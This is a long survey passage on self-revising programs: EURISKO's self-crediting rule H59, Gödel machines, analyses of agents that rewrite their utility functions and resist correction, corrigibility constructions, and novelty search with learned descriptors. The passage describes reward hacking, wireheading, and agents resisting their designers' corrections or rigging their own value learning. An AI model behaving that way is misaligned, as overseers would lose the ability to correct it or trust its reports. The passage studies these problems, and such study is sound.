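3. Choose a rule. EURISKO collected the heuristics attached to the concept or to more general versions of it, tested their conditions and carried out their actions. Other things being equal, it preferred rules that were more specific, ran faster or had a higher Worth. In this case, the rules designed fleets and simulated a battle.
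4. Review the result. EURISKO compared the two fleets and framed several general rules, any of which would have picked the winner. It tested these against past battles. If more than one survived, it designed new fleets that each followed one rule and broke the others, and made them fight.

The energy gun shows how the ratings changed. Its Worth started at 500. Dozens of simulated battles showed that a ship could carry enough armour to make energy guns harmless, and almost every fleet then did so. Ships with energy guns kept losing, and the weapon's Worth fell to 100.

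The same unit had a second score, MyWorth, for how useful it had been to EURISKO's own work. This score fell from 500 to 400 after the program looked for analogies between energy guns and other weapons and found little. MyWorth is closer to a criterion of interestingness, since it rates what is worth thinking about rather than what is worth putting on a ship. It was also less tied to anything outside the program. The game's rules decided who won a battle, but the only evidence of how fruitful a concept had been was EURISKO's record of its own work.

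EURISKO did not always identify the right cause. Energy guns failed mainly because of armour, but they also cannot fire at long range. The program concluded from their failure that a weapon useless at one range is probably not worth having in large numbers. Lenat still considered this good advice.

The resulting fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. Most opponents had about 20 ships with one huge gun each. EURISKO won the national tournament in 1981 and, after the organisers changed the rules, won again in 1982 with a very different fleet. Lenat acknowledges that the program had found loopholes in the game more than truths about naval warfare. For instance, a hit on the crew cut its number to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit then left 100, which was still enough.

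### Rule H59

Lenat wanted EURISKO to find loopholes in Traveller so that he could win, but loopholes were a problem in the program's own machinery, much of which it could also change. The loop of topics, tasks and rules was itself a set of units, so that EURISKO could improve it. Lenat reports that changes to this control code "always resulted in bugs", which he attributes to an inadequate mastery of programming and of models of learning. Smaller edits occasionally helped. When EURISKO found that one LISP test for equality was a faster and stricter version of another, it tried swapping them in its own code. Most swaps were useless or introduced errors, but a few were improvements.

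EURISKO could even revise the authority it gave its user. It put requests from the keyboard on its agenda with a very high but finite priority, and it dealt with interruptions quickly only because some of its rules required it to.

One of the first heuristics that EURISKO wrote, H59, soon reached a Worth of 999. Lenat was excited but could not see what made it so good. After monitoring it carefully, he found that whenever the program made a conjecture with a high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. In Johnson's version, the rule searched the new concepts for those with the highest Worth and wrote its name in the slot for their creator. In both versions, H59 only recorded itself as the source of other rules' work.

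H59 exploited the rule for assigning credit, which rewarded a heuristic for any valuable find that listed it as a discoverer. It did not lower the standard for conjectures. The ones it added its name to had earned their ratings, so rescoring old conjectures would have revealed nothing. Suppose, for illustration, that a heuristic's Worth is the average worth of the finds that list it as a discoverer. A heuristic that makes three finds, worth 300, 500 and 900, scores about 567. One that makes no finds but adds its name to every find worth 900 or more scores at least 900, because no low-value finds bring down its average.

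This is self-serving revision, and selection for high Worth was enough to favour it. H59 could also have done more harm than an ordinary useless rule. EURISKO preferred rules with high Worth and tried to generalise whatever had often succeeded, so it would probably have made variants of H59. Deleting H59 and checking whether good conjectures kept arriving at the same rate would have exposed it.

Lenat says that this kind of trick was particularly hard to prevent. The rules had full access to EURISKO's code, so they would have had access to any safeguard he added. He eventually set aside a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the program could not modify.

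He mentions a second bug that the protected code might not have stopped. During an experiment, EURISKO came up with a heuristic that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be deleted. This heuristic applied to itself, and by luck it was one of the first that EURISKO deleted. No part of the program gained from the rule, and it could take effect without falsifying any records, because deleting heuristics was a normal part of EURISKO's work.

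### Where Lenat stopped the regress

Lenat's trouble with safeguards is a practical example of the regress, since any check that the rules could edit would need a further check. Lenat chose to stop the regress at the protected layer, which the rules could not edit, but nothing in EURISKO's own standards made that layer the right place to stop.

This doesn't mean that Lenat's choice was arbitrary or that he should have avoided it. EURISKO's LISP interpreter was already fixed, but it would run H59 just as it would run a rule that had earned its credit. After the change, the fixed part also included a standard for which rules deserved credit. Someone who knew that standard could predict that a rule that only added its name to other rules' discoveries would no longer reach a rating of 999. The protected layer therefore contains an objective, though a modest one, by the test proposed earlier for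 when a fixed part amounts to one.

How much the protected layer achieves depends on what is in it, which Lenat doesn't describe. If it records which rule was running when a conjecture appeared, and ignores any name that a rule writes afterwards, H59 would get no credit. But a new rule might earn credit just by starting other, more productive rules. It may deserve that credit, since choosing the right rule at the right time is useful, and EURISKO's own control loop did little else. Whoever writes the protected code has to decide what counts as contributing to a discovery, and the program cannot correct a bad decision.

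Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, identify a general drawback of fixing the evaluation. The value of a new concept may lie in problems that nobody can state without it, so an evaluator built for the old problems may reject it. Entropy and the gene, for example, did not become important by scoring well on existing measures. This is a reason to protect as little as possible from revision, and Lenat kept his protected layer small. Guarding the record of who discovered what does not require judging which discoveries are valuable.

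### How much of the success was Lenat's

Like the protected layer, some of the evaluation of heuristics was outside EURISKO's control. Ren and colleagues repeat Schmidhuber's 1987 objection that programs like EURISKO depended heavily on their user, who interpreted the results and removed unproductive heuristics by hand. On this view, EURISKO could not really assign credit without a person.

Lenat had already conceded much of this. He left EURISKO running overnight and went through the results each morning, removing heuristics that he thought invalid or undesirable and rewarding those he "understood and liked". He therefore divided the credit for the first Traveller win 60/40 between himself and the program, and said neither could have won alone. According to him, EURISKO came up with all the innovative designs and recognised the importance of most of them. He noticed the importance of the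 rest, and sometimes caught errors that would have wasted a lot of the program's time.

EURISKO spent 1,300 hours on Traveller, and Lenat reviewed its work about every 12 hours, or roughly 108 times. Johnson puts the number of simulated battles at some 10,000, or about 90 between reviews. That left the program a lot of room to find things, but it also gave Lenat about a hundred chances to shape what it kept according to his taste. He rewarded the heuristics he understood, which put those that worked for reasons he couldn't follow at a disadvantage.

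There is good evidence that Lenat did not simply supply the winning fleet himself. He had never played Traveller before the tournament, and he started EURISKO with the conventional fleet of 20 large ships. The game's designers had arrived at a similar fleet when they used a detailed mathematical model to search for the best one. The winning fleet differed from the starting one in almost every way. The tournament also tested the fleet independently of Lenat's taste, but it tested only the fleet and couldn't show whether he or EURISKO had done more to produce it.

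The evidence is weaker in mathematics, where there was no tournament. EURISKO considered about a thousand new concepts in 500 hours and rated 200 of them interesting, and Lenat says human inspection later confirmed this. He mentions no inspection of the other 800, so it is hard to know how many good ideas the program missed. He also says EURISKO found no powerful new heuristics specific to set theory or number theory.

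An outside attempt to rebuild the programs found that Lenat had helped AM in a subtler way. Haase (1986), in *Discovery Systems*, reports a prototype, closely based on EURISKO's design, that reproduced about half of AM's published performance. AM's most important step was finding a way to turn any two lists of the same length into identical lists, by replacing every element with the symbol T. A list of three apples and a list of three cars both become T, T, T. AM had a class of lists of Ts, which Lenat renamed "numbers". Haase (1987), in a second paper of the same title, argues that Lenat's renaming supplied a connection that AM had never made. AM had a representative for each group of equally long lists, but no concept of the groups themselves.

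Unlike the worry about Traveller, this one applies even if Lenat never steered the program. He only had to recognise something familiar in the output and describe it in words that implied more than the program had done. Lenat and Brown raise the problem themselves in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, asking "where the meaning really resides" in concepts that programs discover. The lists of Ts were useful to AM whatever anyone called them, because they led it to arithmetic and the primes. But calling them "numbers" makes AM's discovery of them look larger than it was.

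Other researchers complained that they could not tell what had caused the results. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) found AM's techniques "somewhat obscure in spite of the impressive performance". Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a methodological failure because nobody had done follow-up studies to explain its successes and failures. That seems too harsh on Lenat, who spent years on the question and changed his mind about the answer. Haase thought Lenat's willingness to return to a famous program's failures was unusual in AI. Still, Lenat was studying his own programs, and few others could examine EURISKO.

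The doubts lasted for decades. *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009), a forum post, asks whether EURISKO might have been a case of Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from people around it. Lenat later said that he had kept no copy of the code. In November 2023, after he died, White_Flame announced in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that both programs had been found among Lenat's old Stanford files, which were password-protected while he was alive. In *EURISKO*, another programmer, seveno4, has since published a version that runs on modern computers. Anyone can now see what EURISKO does without a person reviewing its work each morning, but the code alone can't show which heuristics Lenat removed in 1981 or how the fleet would have looked if he had kept them.

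## The Gödel machine and judging a new goal by the present one

H59 could cheat because nothing in EURISKO checked a new rule before it took effect. Lenat responded by preventing the rules from changing some of the code. Another approach is to allow changes to any of the code, but require a proof that each change is an improvement. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes such a program, named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who constructed formulas that refer to themselves.

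The machine runs for T steps and has a utility function u, usually the total reward it can expect from now until the end. It starts with two programs. One deals with the environment, perhaps badly. The other searches for proofs, using axioms that describe the hardware, the software, the environment and u itself. The search works as follows:

1. Write a candidate program, called switchprog, that would rewrite some or all of the software.
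2. Look for a proof that handing control to switchprog at a particular time t₁ gives higher utility than carrying on.
3. If the search finds a proof before t₁, set a "switchbit" to 1 and run switchprog. Otherwise, leave the bit at 0 and keep searching.

In symbols, the machine has to prove that

$$u\big[s(t_1)\oplus(\text{switchbit}=1),\,\mathrm{Env}(t_1)\big] > u\big[s(t_1)\oplus(\text{switchbit}=0),\,\mathrm{Env}(t_1)\big]$$

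where s is the state of the machine, Env is the state of the environment, and ⊕ means that only the switchbit differs. The proof need not calculate either side. If a rewrite takes a moment and doubles the speed of the proof search for years afterwards, it may be easy to show that the left side is larger without knowing how large.

A rewrite may replace the proof searcher, the axioms and the utility function u. According to a restatement of the design in *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), it can't replace the clock or the inputs from the environment, which only the hardware can change. The hardware's own rules also stay the same.

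### What the optimality theorem proves

A program that accepts every improvement it finds may take a small gain now and miss a larger one later. Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem states that a Gödel machine avoids this, because any rewrite it makes has higher utility than waiting for its proof searcher to find another.

Suppose the machine's job is to prove deep theorems. Its expected total is 10 with its present methods and 12 with a rewrite it has found. If it kept searching, it would find another rewrite that raised the total to 15, even after the delay. Leaving the switchbit at 0, which keeps the present software, is therefore worth 15, because that software includes the searcher that would find the better rewrite. To adopt the first rewrite, the machine would have to prove that 12 is greater than 15, which it can't do if its axioms are sound, so it keeps searching.

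The same comparison covers later rewrites, because the value of switching includes the effects of any changes the new software will make to itself. Schmidhuber says that this collapses all the meta-levels into one.

In the theorem, a "globally optimal" rewrite is only one that is better than waiting for the present searcher to find another. It may not be the best possible program, which the searcher might never find. The theorem also assumes that the axioms are consistent, but consistent axioms can still be false. If they misdescribe the environment, a valid proof can lead the machine to make a harmful rewrite.

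Because of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, some useful rewrites also have no proof. The machine must ignore these, along with any whose proof it can't find in time. Schmidhuber thinks this should not worry us, because people can't do much in such cases either. His argument seems hasty, since people often adopt improvements because they worked in trials. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace the proof with a statistical certificate that controls the risk of accepting a bad change. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) reports that practical systems built on language models rely on testing. Hyperagents and the Red Queen Gödel Machine both do so.

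### When the machine may change its goal

A Gödel machine's utility function can be a criterion of interestingness. *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (2007), for example, uses the objective from its theory of curiosity as the utility function. The machine may replace this function like any other part of its code, but only after proving that the replacement is better according to the present function. Schmidhuber therefore rejects the worry that the machine might adopt a "bogus" utility function that promises enormous rewards for nothing.

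This still permits some surprising changes. Suppose u counts deep theorems, and switching to a function that rewards odd little lemmas would lead to 14 deep theorems instead of 10, because the lemmas are useful. If the machine can prove this, it will switch. Novelty search's success in the maze suggests that such cases are plausible.

After the switch, u may no longer exist anywhere in the code. But the machine adopted the new function because of how it would affect u, including through any later changes of function. Knowing u could therefore help someone predict a good deal about the machine, even though they might never find u by reading its current code. The regress argument was about a fixed part that keeps running, whereas here the objective can shape the whole run even after the machine has deleted it.

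Schmidhuber also describes a relaxed version, which replaces > with ≥ and so accepts any rewrite that does not make things worse. This machine could add preferences to its criterion where u has none, but they could not conflict with u. For example, it might come to favour the more elegant of two equally deep theorems, as long as this never caused it to miss a deep theorem.

### Three ways of valuing the future

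In a Gödel machine, the present utility function judges every proposed replacement, but a designer could easily build an agent that works differently. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, study agents whose every action also chooses the utility function for the next step. They compare three ways of valuing the future:

- A hedonistic agent scores each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment.
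- An ignorant agent scores the future by its present function, but overlooks the effect of a change on its own later actions.
- A realistic agent also uses its present function, and recognises that after a change it will act on the new one.

Let uₜ be the utility function at time t, hₖ the history up to step k, and γ a discount factor between 0 and 1. The three values of an action are then

$$Q^{\mathrm{hedonistic}}=\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{old}}\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_{k+1}(h_k)\Big]$$

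$$Q^{\mathrm{ignorant}}=\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{old}}\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_t(h_k)\Big]$$

$$Q^{\mathrm{realistic}}=\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{new}}\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_t(h_k)\Big]$$

E_old is the expectation if the agent keeps following its original plan, and E_new is the expectation if the changed agent chooses the actions.

Suppose a program's present criterion counts the deep theorems it proves, and the program predicts that it will prove 10 this year. If it switched to a criterion that counts every true statement, including trivial identities such as 1 + 1 = 2, it would write down 1,000 identities and prove no deep theorems.

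| Agent | Value of keeping the criterion | Value of switching | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 10 | 1,000 | Switches |
| Ignorant | 10 | 10 | Could do either |
| Realistic | 10 | 0 | Keeps it |

Everitt and colleagues prove that it is always optimal for the hedonistic agent to adopt a function that gives the top score whatever happens. In their example, a chess program discovers a bug in its text interface that lets it type a command setting its own utility to 1. After this self-serving revision, the program has no reason to play well, and its only aim is to stop anyone from changing the function back.

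The ignorant agent does not want to switch criteria, but it sees no harm in switching because it expects to go on proving deep theorems under either one. It might therefore switch by accident and then prove no deep theorems.

The realistic agent predicts that switching would leave it with 10 fewer deep theorems. Everitt and colleagues prove that if such an agent starts with an optimal plan, every later version of it will still act optimally by the original utility function. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already argued that an agent would not change its utility function, but it assumed that the agent modified itself only when doing so was strictly better, an assumption Everitt and colleagues drop. A Gödel machine makes the same comparison as the realistic agent but also requires a proof.

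The result protects the utility function but not the information that goes into it. The realistic chess program might still tamper with the chessboard software so that it reports wins, and a theorem-prover might corrupt its proof checker. The result also doesn't make the original function a good one. If the function measures a theorem's depth by the length of its proof, the realistic agent will pad its proofs and keep the flawed measure.

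### The cost of judging by present standards

Suppose the program comes across theorems that are easy to prove but connect distant fields. Its present criterion gives them no value. Under a new criterion that valued both kinds, the program would prove 7 deep theorems and 6 connecting ones. Many mathematicians would prefer that to 10 deep theorems. The realistic agent rejects the new criterion because its present one counts only the deep theorems, which would fall from 10 to 7.

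It refuses for the same reason that it refused to count identities. By its present criterion, the two replacements differ only in how many deep theorems it would lose by adopting them, so it cannot recognise one as an improvement and the other as cheating. This is a serious problem for anyone who hoped that self-revision would remove a hidden objective. The realistic agent judges every change to its criterion by the criterion it already has, so it rejects real revisions as well as self-serving ones. It can adopt better means to its present ends and settle questions on which it has no view, but it won't give up any of its present ends for new ones.

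Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct a mistake in its utility function. *The Veto Variable* (2026) infers that such an agent would treat the people who set its goal as another part of the environment to shape. Everitt and colleagues also note that if designers intend the function to change as the agent learns, the agent may turn itself into one that no longer learns.

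The agent may also stop exploring if exploration lowers its expected utility, which would end an open-ended search. This isn't inevitable, because, as Schmidhuber points out, it may be worthwhile for a Gödel machine to run experiments whose results it can't predict. But he also describes environments where the best policy is to repeat one rewarding action forever. There the machine may delete its proof searcher, and with it the ability to revise itself, because that ability no longer increases its expected utility.

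### Accepting a change without judging it

An agent would not resist a new criterion if it had nothing to lose by accepting it. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, achieves this with compensation. When the agent receives a signal to replace u with v, its new utility becomes

$$U = v - \mathbb{E}(v \mid \text{change}) + \mathbb{E}(u \mid \text{no change})$$

The theorem-prover that has to start counting identities would score itself by the number of identities, minus the 1,000 it expects, plus the 10 deep theorems it would otherwise have expected. Its expected score is 10 whether or not the change happens, so it has no reason to cause or prevent the change. But before the change, it also gives no weight to what it will value afterwards, so it would use up everything it needed to do well under the new criterion for a tiny gain under the old one.

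Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, proposes a related construction. The agent can refuse any update without penalty. Its reward for an action is the reward it would expect under its original goal if it refused the update, plus a small bonus if it accepts. The theorem-prover would get 10 for refusing and slightly more than 10 for accepting, so it would work as before and accept the update. It receives the whole reward as soon as it chooses the action, so it has no reason to protect its goal for later. In Hudson's tests in simple grid worlds, agents with this reward accepted shutdown requests.

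Both designs let people revise the agent's criterion, but the new criterion has to come from outside the agent. Armstrong's agent has no preference about which new function it receives, so it would be no use for choosing one. Hudson's construction accepts only updates that arrive through designated channels, and it discourages the agent from deliberately modifying its own goal.

### Learning about a fixed target

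The main alternative is to treat the criterion as something the agent doesn't yet know. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, describes agents that can learn any utility function, provided a designer tells them what counts as evidence about it. *Value learners & wireheading*, a forum post, explains how such an agent chooses. It considers each possible future history h and scores that history by the utility functions it would then believe in. It takes the action a that maximises

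$$\sum_h P(h\mid a)\sum_u P(u\mid h)\,u(h)$$

Suppose the theorem-prover should value either only deep theorems or only connecting ones, and it assigns each possibility a probability of 50%. It can prove 10 theorems of one kind, or it can first ask a panel of mathematicians which kind to value and then prove 9 of that kind. Its expected value is 5 if it doesn't ask, because it has a 50% chance of choosing the wrong kind, and 9 if it does. The agent therefore seeks evidence that may completely change what it works on.

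This depends on scoring each future by what the agent would believe in that future. If it used its present half-and-half beliefs throughout, 9 theorems of either kind would be worth only 4.5, and it would not ask. Armstrong shows that even the correct formula leaves a problem when the agent can predict which way its values will move. He therefore requires that no action should change the expected probability that a given criterion is right:

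$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(u\text{ is right})\mid a\big] = P(u\text{ is right})$$

The answer may still move the probability from a half to 0 or 1, as long as the agent can't make either answer more likely. Armstrong adds that this must also hold given any particular fact. Otherwise, the agent could avoid learning that the right kind of theorem is always the harder kind, even though doing so favours neither kind overall.

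In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) tested what happens when the condition fails. A simulated robot could collect money, worth 10 if it should be a banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 if it should be a doctor. Each move subtracted 0.1. The robot learned its proper career from whichever parent it asked first, and until then it gave each career equal weight. When both parents would say "doctor", the robot avoided asking and took the money. It scored 4.9 by its own equal weighting but −0.1 by the parents' standard. A robot whose goal was set by what its mother would say, whether or not it asked her, went straight to the stethoscope and earned 0.9.

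Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process "riggable" if the agent's choices can push the expected result in some direction, and "uninfluenceable" if the result depends only on facts about the environment. Following instructions that somebody put in an envelope an hour ago is uninfluenceable, but following whatever instructions are in the envelope an hour from now is riggable, because the agent can write them itself. They warn that a process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs, so designers have to settle much of it in advance.

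### Whether learning a criterion is revising it

Dewey's agent can go from valuing deep theorems to valuing connecting ones, which looks like a change of criterion. But the inner sum in its formula is a single function of the history:

$$W(h)=\sum_u P(u\mid h)\,u(h)$$

W stays the same throughout. It gives high scores to histories in which the program proves the kind of theorem the mathematicians ask for, whether connecting theorems or deep ones. The program has learned which kind they are asking for.

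A realistic agent might therefore welcome learning that takes place within W, because new evidence helps it achieve what it already values. It might abolish learning that replaces one utility function with another, because it has the same reason to prevent this as any other replacement. A value learner would also resist a change to W. If its designers decided that it should have asked computer scientists instead of mathematicians, it would see this as a threat to its goal, unless its rules already counted the designers' opinion as evidence.

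So this approach only moves the hidden objective into the rule for what counts as evidence. That can still be a great improvement, because the designer can specify whom to ask without knowing the answer, and the answer may surprise everyone involved.

It also assumes that the thing being learned is fixed, which is doubtful for interestingness. Mathematicians' tastes may change because of what the program shows them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight ways of aligning a system with preferences that it can influence. It finds that each either may allow undesirable influence or is too risk-averse to be practical. A designer could keep the target fixed by using the judgments mathematicians would have made if the program had never run. That would prevent manipulation, but it would also exclude anything they could learn to appreciate only by studying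 the program's discoveries.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy*, the philosopher John Dewey (not the Dewey who wrote *Learning What to Value*) gave up the search for an ultimate end and looked instead for a method of improving value judgements. In a program, that method would be the revision rule, and it might favour no particular kind of theorem. But its designer would still have to say what makes one judgement better than another, and a Gödel machine could adopt the method only if doing so served its existing goal.

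## Learning anew what counts as different: DeLeNoX, AURORA and HOLMES

A Gödel machine changes its criterion only after proving that the change is worthwhile by its current one. Several working programs revise theirs without this check. They search for novelty, periodically relearn the descriptor they use to compare finds from what they have found so far, and then use the new one even if it does poorly by the old standard. They do this because a new descriptor can separate finds that the old one treated as identical.

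The usual tool is an autoencoder, a neural network with two halves. The encoder compresses an input, such as an image, into a short list of numbers called the code, and the decoder tries to rebuild the input from the code. Training adjusts both halves to reduce the reconstruction loss, which is typically the average squared difference between the n numbers in the input, pⱼ, and those in the rebuilt version, p′ⱼ:

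$$\text{loss} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(p_j - p'_j\big)^2$$

The code is much shorter than the input, so the network has to use it for the ways in which its training examples differ. Anything they all share, the decoder can learn to draw every time. This makes the code a natural descriptor, and the loop runs as follows:

1. Search for novelty with the present descriptor and store the finds in the archive.
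2. Train the autoencoder on the archive.
3. Use the encoder as the new descriptor, so that the distance between two finds is the distance between their codes.
4. Recompute the descriptor of every find in the archive, and with it the find's novelty.
5. Go back to step 1.

In the terms of the regress argument, the encoder is the criterion, the archive is the history, and the training procedure is the revision rule.

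### Spaceships from DeLeNoX

*Transforming Exploratory Creativity with DeLeNoX* (Liapis, Martínez and colleagues, 2021; first presented in 2013) describes a program that uses "its own evolving interestingness criterion". DeLeNoX (Deep Learning Novelty Explorer) designs spaceships for arcade games, as images 49 pixels square. Small networks draw the ships, and mutation makes these networks more elaborate as the search goes on. Each ship must be in one piece and span at least half the image's width and half its height.

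In each round, DeLeNoX ran 100 separate searches of 50 generations and kept the ten most novel ships from each. It then trained a new autoencoder on these 1,000 ships, blanking about a tenth of the pixels so that the network had to learn typical shapes to fill the gaps. The encoder's 64 outputs became the next round's descriptor. Liapis and colleagues compared six rounds of this with six rounds that kept the initial descriptor, which they had trained on very simple ships.

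The early ships were mostly V-shaped, and the early features responded to diagonal edges. Later ships had curves and then spikes, and later features responded to round or vertical areas. With the fixed descriptor, the ships stayed much simpler, although the networks that drew them had grown in the same way, so the descriptor was apparently limiting the search.

This comparison rests mainly on looking at sample ships, because the diversity scores are hard to interpret. Liapis and colleagues scored the ships from every round, including those from the run with the fixed descriptor, with each round's features. Some of the later features gave high diversity scores to nearly all the ships, even simple ones that had played no part in the training, which they take as a sign that the later features are more general. That may be right, but the same ships scored higher under these features, so a higher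 score in a later round doesn't show that the ships had become more varied. Liapis and colleagues also note that DeLeNoX's results are hard to evaluate because it works independently of human taste.

DeLeNoX skips step 4 of the loop because it empties its archive at the start of each round to save computing time. Two of the six sample ships from the last round look simple again, probably because the program had no record of the simple ships it had drawn before.

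Any ship from a later round could in principle have turned up in an earlier one, but it was very unlikely to, and Liapis and colleagues don't claim that retraining makes new ships possible. This account is close to Luke and Cronin's view of transformation as a change in how likely a creator is to find each idea.

### Robots that learn to describe their own behaviour

AURORA (Autonomous Robots that Realize their Abilities) applies the loop to robots. It is a quality-diversity algorithm, which means it collects behaviours that are both good and different from one another. If two behaviours have nearly the same descriptor, it keeps only the better one.

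Cully (2019), in *Autonomous skill discovery with Quality-Diversity and Unsupervised Descriptors*, first tested AURORA on a simulated launcher that threw a projectile. AURORA received 50 successive positions of the projectile, or 100 numbers, and compressed them to two. A person who knows some physics would instead describe a throw by the height and distance of its highest point. Cully ran a search with that hand-coded descriptor and measured how much the spread of throws from each other method differed from the spread this search produced, with zero meaning a perfect match.

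| Descriptor | Departure from the hand-coded result |
|---|---|
| Principal component analysis, retrained during the search | 0.05 |
| Principal component analysis, trained once beforehand | 0.05 |
| Autoencoder, retrained during the search | 0.10 |
| Autoencoder, trained once beforehand | 0.53 |
| The launcher's own settings | 0.69 |

Principal component analysis is a simpler way to compress data. It keeps the combinations of inputs that vary most, so it is a practical version of the revision rule that ranked size above hue because size already varied more. That rule could trap the drawing program, but here principal component analysis did as well as anything else, presumably because two numbers are enough to describe a throw.

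The retrained version of this method did no better than the fixed one. The fixed autoencoder did much worse than the retrained one, but Cully suspects that it had overfitted its data, because its training lacked a safeguard that the retrained one had. So the experiment gives little reason to think that retraining produced better throws. The advantage of retraining was that nobody had to supply 10,000 sample throws before the search began.

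Richer inputs show more of what a learned descriptor can add. In *Unsupervised Behaviour Discovery with Quality-Diversity Optimisation*, Grillotti and Cully (2021) tested AURORA on three tasks. Its input was an overhead picture of the robot in the maze and six-legged robot tasks, and the path of the puck in the air-hockey task. They compared it with a similar algorithm that used only the final position of the robot or puck. Over 20 runs of each task, AURORA reached nearly as many positions, although nothing in its setup specified that position mattered.

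It also found differences that the hand-coded descriptor could not capture. In some runs the six-legged robot learned to roll onto its back, and the puck took more varied paths to the same spot. The robot ended up in a wider range of orientations than with the hand-coded descriptor only when the code had more than two numbers. In air hockey, however, the hand-coded version found movements that used less energy.

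### What retraining throws away

Relearning the descriptor also changes which past finds count as distinct. Suppose AURORA requires codes to be at least 2 apart, and three throws have the codes 1, 4 and 7. After retraining, their codes are 1, 1.5 and 7. The first two are now too close, so AURORA deletes the worse one, even though neither throw has changed.

The next encoder trains on an archive without the deleted throw, so it has slightly less training signal for telling such throws apart. If this continues, the criterion could drift until the program no longer makes a distinction its users care about. Cully reports that the collection often shrank after retraining but quickly grew back as AURORA found new kinds of behaviour. However, the new behaviours need not replace those that were lost.

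Grillotti and Cully could check for such losses because they had a hand-coded measure that AURORA wasn't given and couldn't change. By that measure, AURORA kept most of the positions it reached as long as it retrained often enough. They scheduled retraining at iterations 10, 30, 60, 100 and so on. When they made the gaps more than ten times as long, the six-legged robot's coverage of positions fell significantly. They suggest that if most of the collection is replaced between two trainings, each new encoder may differ so much from the last that the search becomes unstable.

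Another source of loss was the rule that keeps the collection near a target size. At every iteration, AURORA adjusts d, the minimum distance between codes:

$$d \leftarrow d\,\big(1 + K(\text{size} - \text{target})\big)$$

A larger d makes it harder for new behaviours to be added, but old ones are removed only when AURORA checks the collection by taking every behaviour out and trying to add it back. Suppose K is 0.00001 and the collection holds 10,500 behaviours instead of 10,000. Then d grows by 0.5% at each iteration. After 10 iterations it is about 5% larger, but after 500 it is about 12 times as large, and the next check deletes far too many behaviours. Grillotti and Cully observed the collection collapse in this way when they checked it every 500 iterations instead of every 10.

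They also tried choosing parents by how badly the autoencoder reconstructed them, on the theory that a bad reconstruction means something new. On the six-legged robot, coverage fell after 5,000 iterations. They guess that this method filled the collection with odd solutions, which spoiled the autoencoder's training and, in turn, the choice of parents.

It is difficult to choose how much an encoder should keep from earlier training. DeLeNoX resets its network before each round of training, but AURORA never does. When AURORA used two-number codes in the maze, its encoder gave very different codes to robots that had ended up close together. A fresh encoder trained on the same final collection gave a more orderly map, so the order in which AURORA had found things was still affecting what it counted as different.

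### A descriptor that branches

An encoder may also change too little. In *Hierarchically Organized Latent Modules for Exploratory Search in Morphogenetic Systems*, Etcheverry, Moulin-Frier and Oudeyer (2020) studied this problem in Lenia, a continuous version of the Game of Life in which simple local rules make patterns grow on a grid. They began with five fixed descriptors, some designed by hand and some learned in advance. A search using any one of them found patterns that varied greatly by that descriptor but little by the other four. For example, a search using a descriptor designed to capture texture in general produced vertical stripes of every width.

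Retraining a single autoencoder during the search did not solve the problem. The program kept revising its criterion on schedule throughout the 5,000-pattern search, but the autoencoder's features almost stopped changing after the first 200 patterns.

Their alternative, IMGEP-HOLMES, starts with one autoencoder and lets it branch. (IMGEP stands for intrinsically motivated goal exploration process, a search that sets itself targets in descriptor space and tries to reach them.) When an autoencoder's reconstruction loss stops falling, HOLMES does the following:

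1. It freezes that autoencoder.
2. It sorts the patterns there into two clusters by their codes, and fixes the boundary between them.
3. It creates a new autoencoder for each cluster. Each can draw on what the frozen one learned, but develops its own features.
4. It sends every later pattern down the tree to the branch where it belongs, and continues training only the autoencoders at the tips.

After 11 splits the tree had 23 autoencoders, which together were still smaller than the single large one. Their features differed greatly from branch to branch. The single autoencoder found many compact, creature-like patterns but few spreading patterns that resemble animal markings. HOLMES found more of both than random search did. In a longer run of 15,000 patterns, it found creatures that emit other patterns, which Etcheverry and colleagues believe nobody had seen before in two-dimensional Lenia.

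HOLMES avoids one of AURORA's problems because it keeps every pattern in memory and never changes the code of a frozen autoencoder. But it can't undo a bad early split, and Etcheverry and colleagues acknowledge that the frozen boundaries make the design rigid.

A person can steer the search by looking at a few examples from each group at the tips of the tree whenever the tree splits, then scoring the groups. HOLMES then explores the higher-scoring groups more often. Etcheverry and colleagues tested this with a simulated user, a classifier that scored each group by counting its patterns of the preferred kind. About 66 scores over 11 rounds increased the variety of whichever kind the user preferred.

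The scores affect the descriptor only indirectly, by influencing which groups fill up, and therefore which split next and what the new autoencoders learn. A real user would also choose among groups that HOLMES had already formed, much as the gallery's visitors vote only on drawings that the program has kept.

### What stays fixed

| System | Raw input | Network | Retraining | Earlier finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
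| DeLeNoX | Half of a symmetrical 49 × 49 image | One, reset each time | After each round of search | Forgotten |
| AURORA | A 64 × 64 picture or a puck's path | One, never reset | At growing intervals | Rescored, and deleted if too similar |
| HOLMES | The final 256 × 256 pattern | A tree that grows by a fixed rule | Every 100 patterns | All kept |

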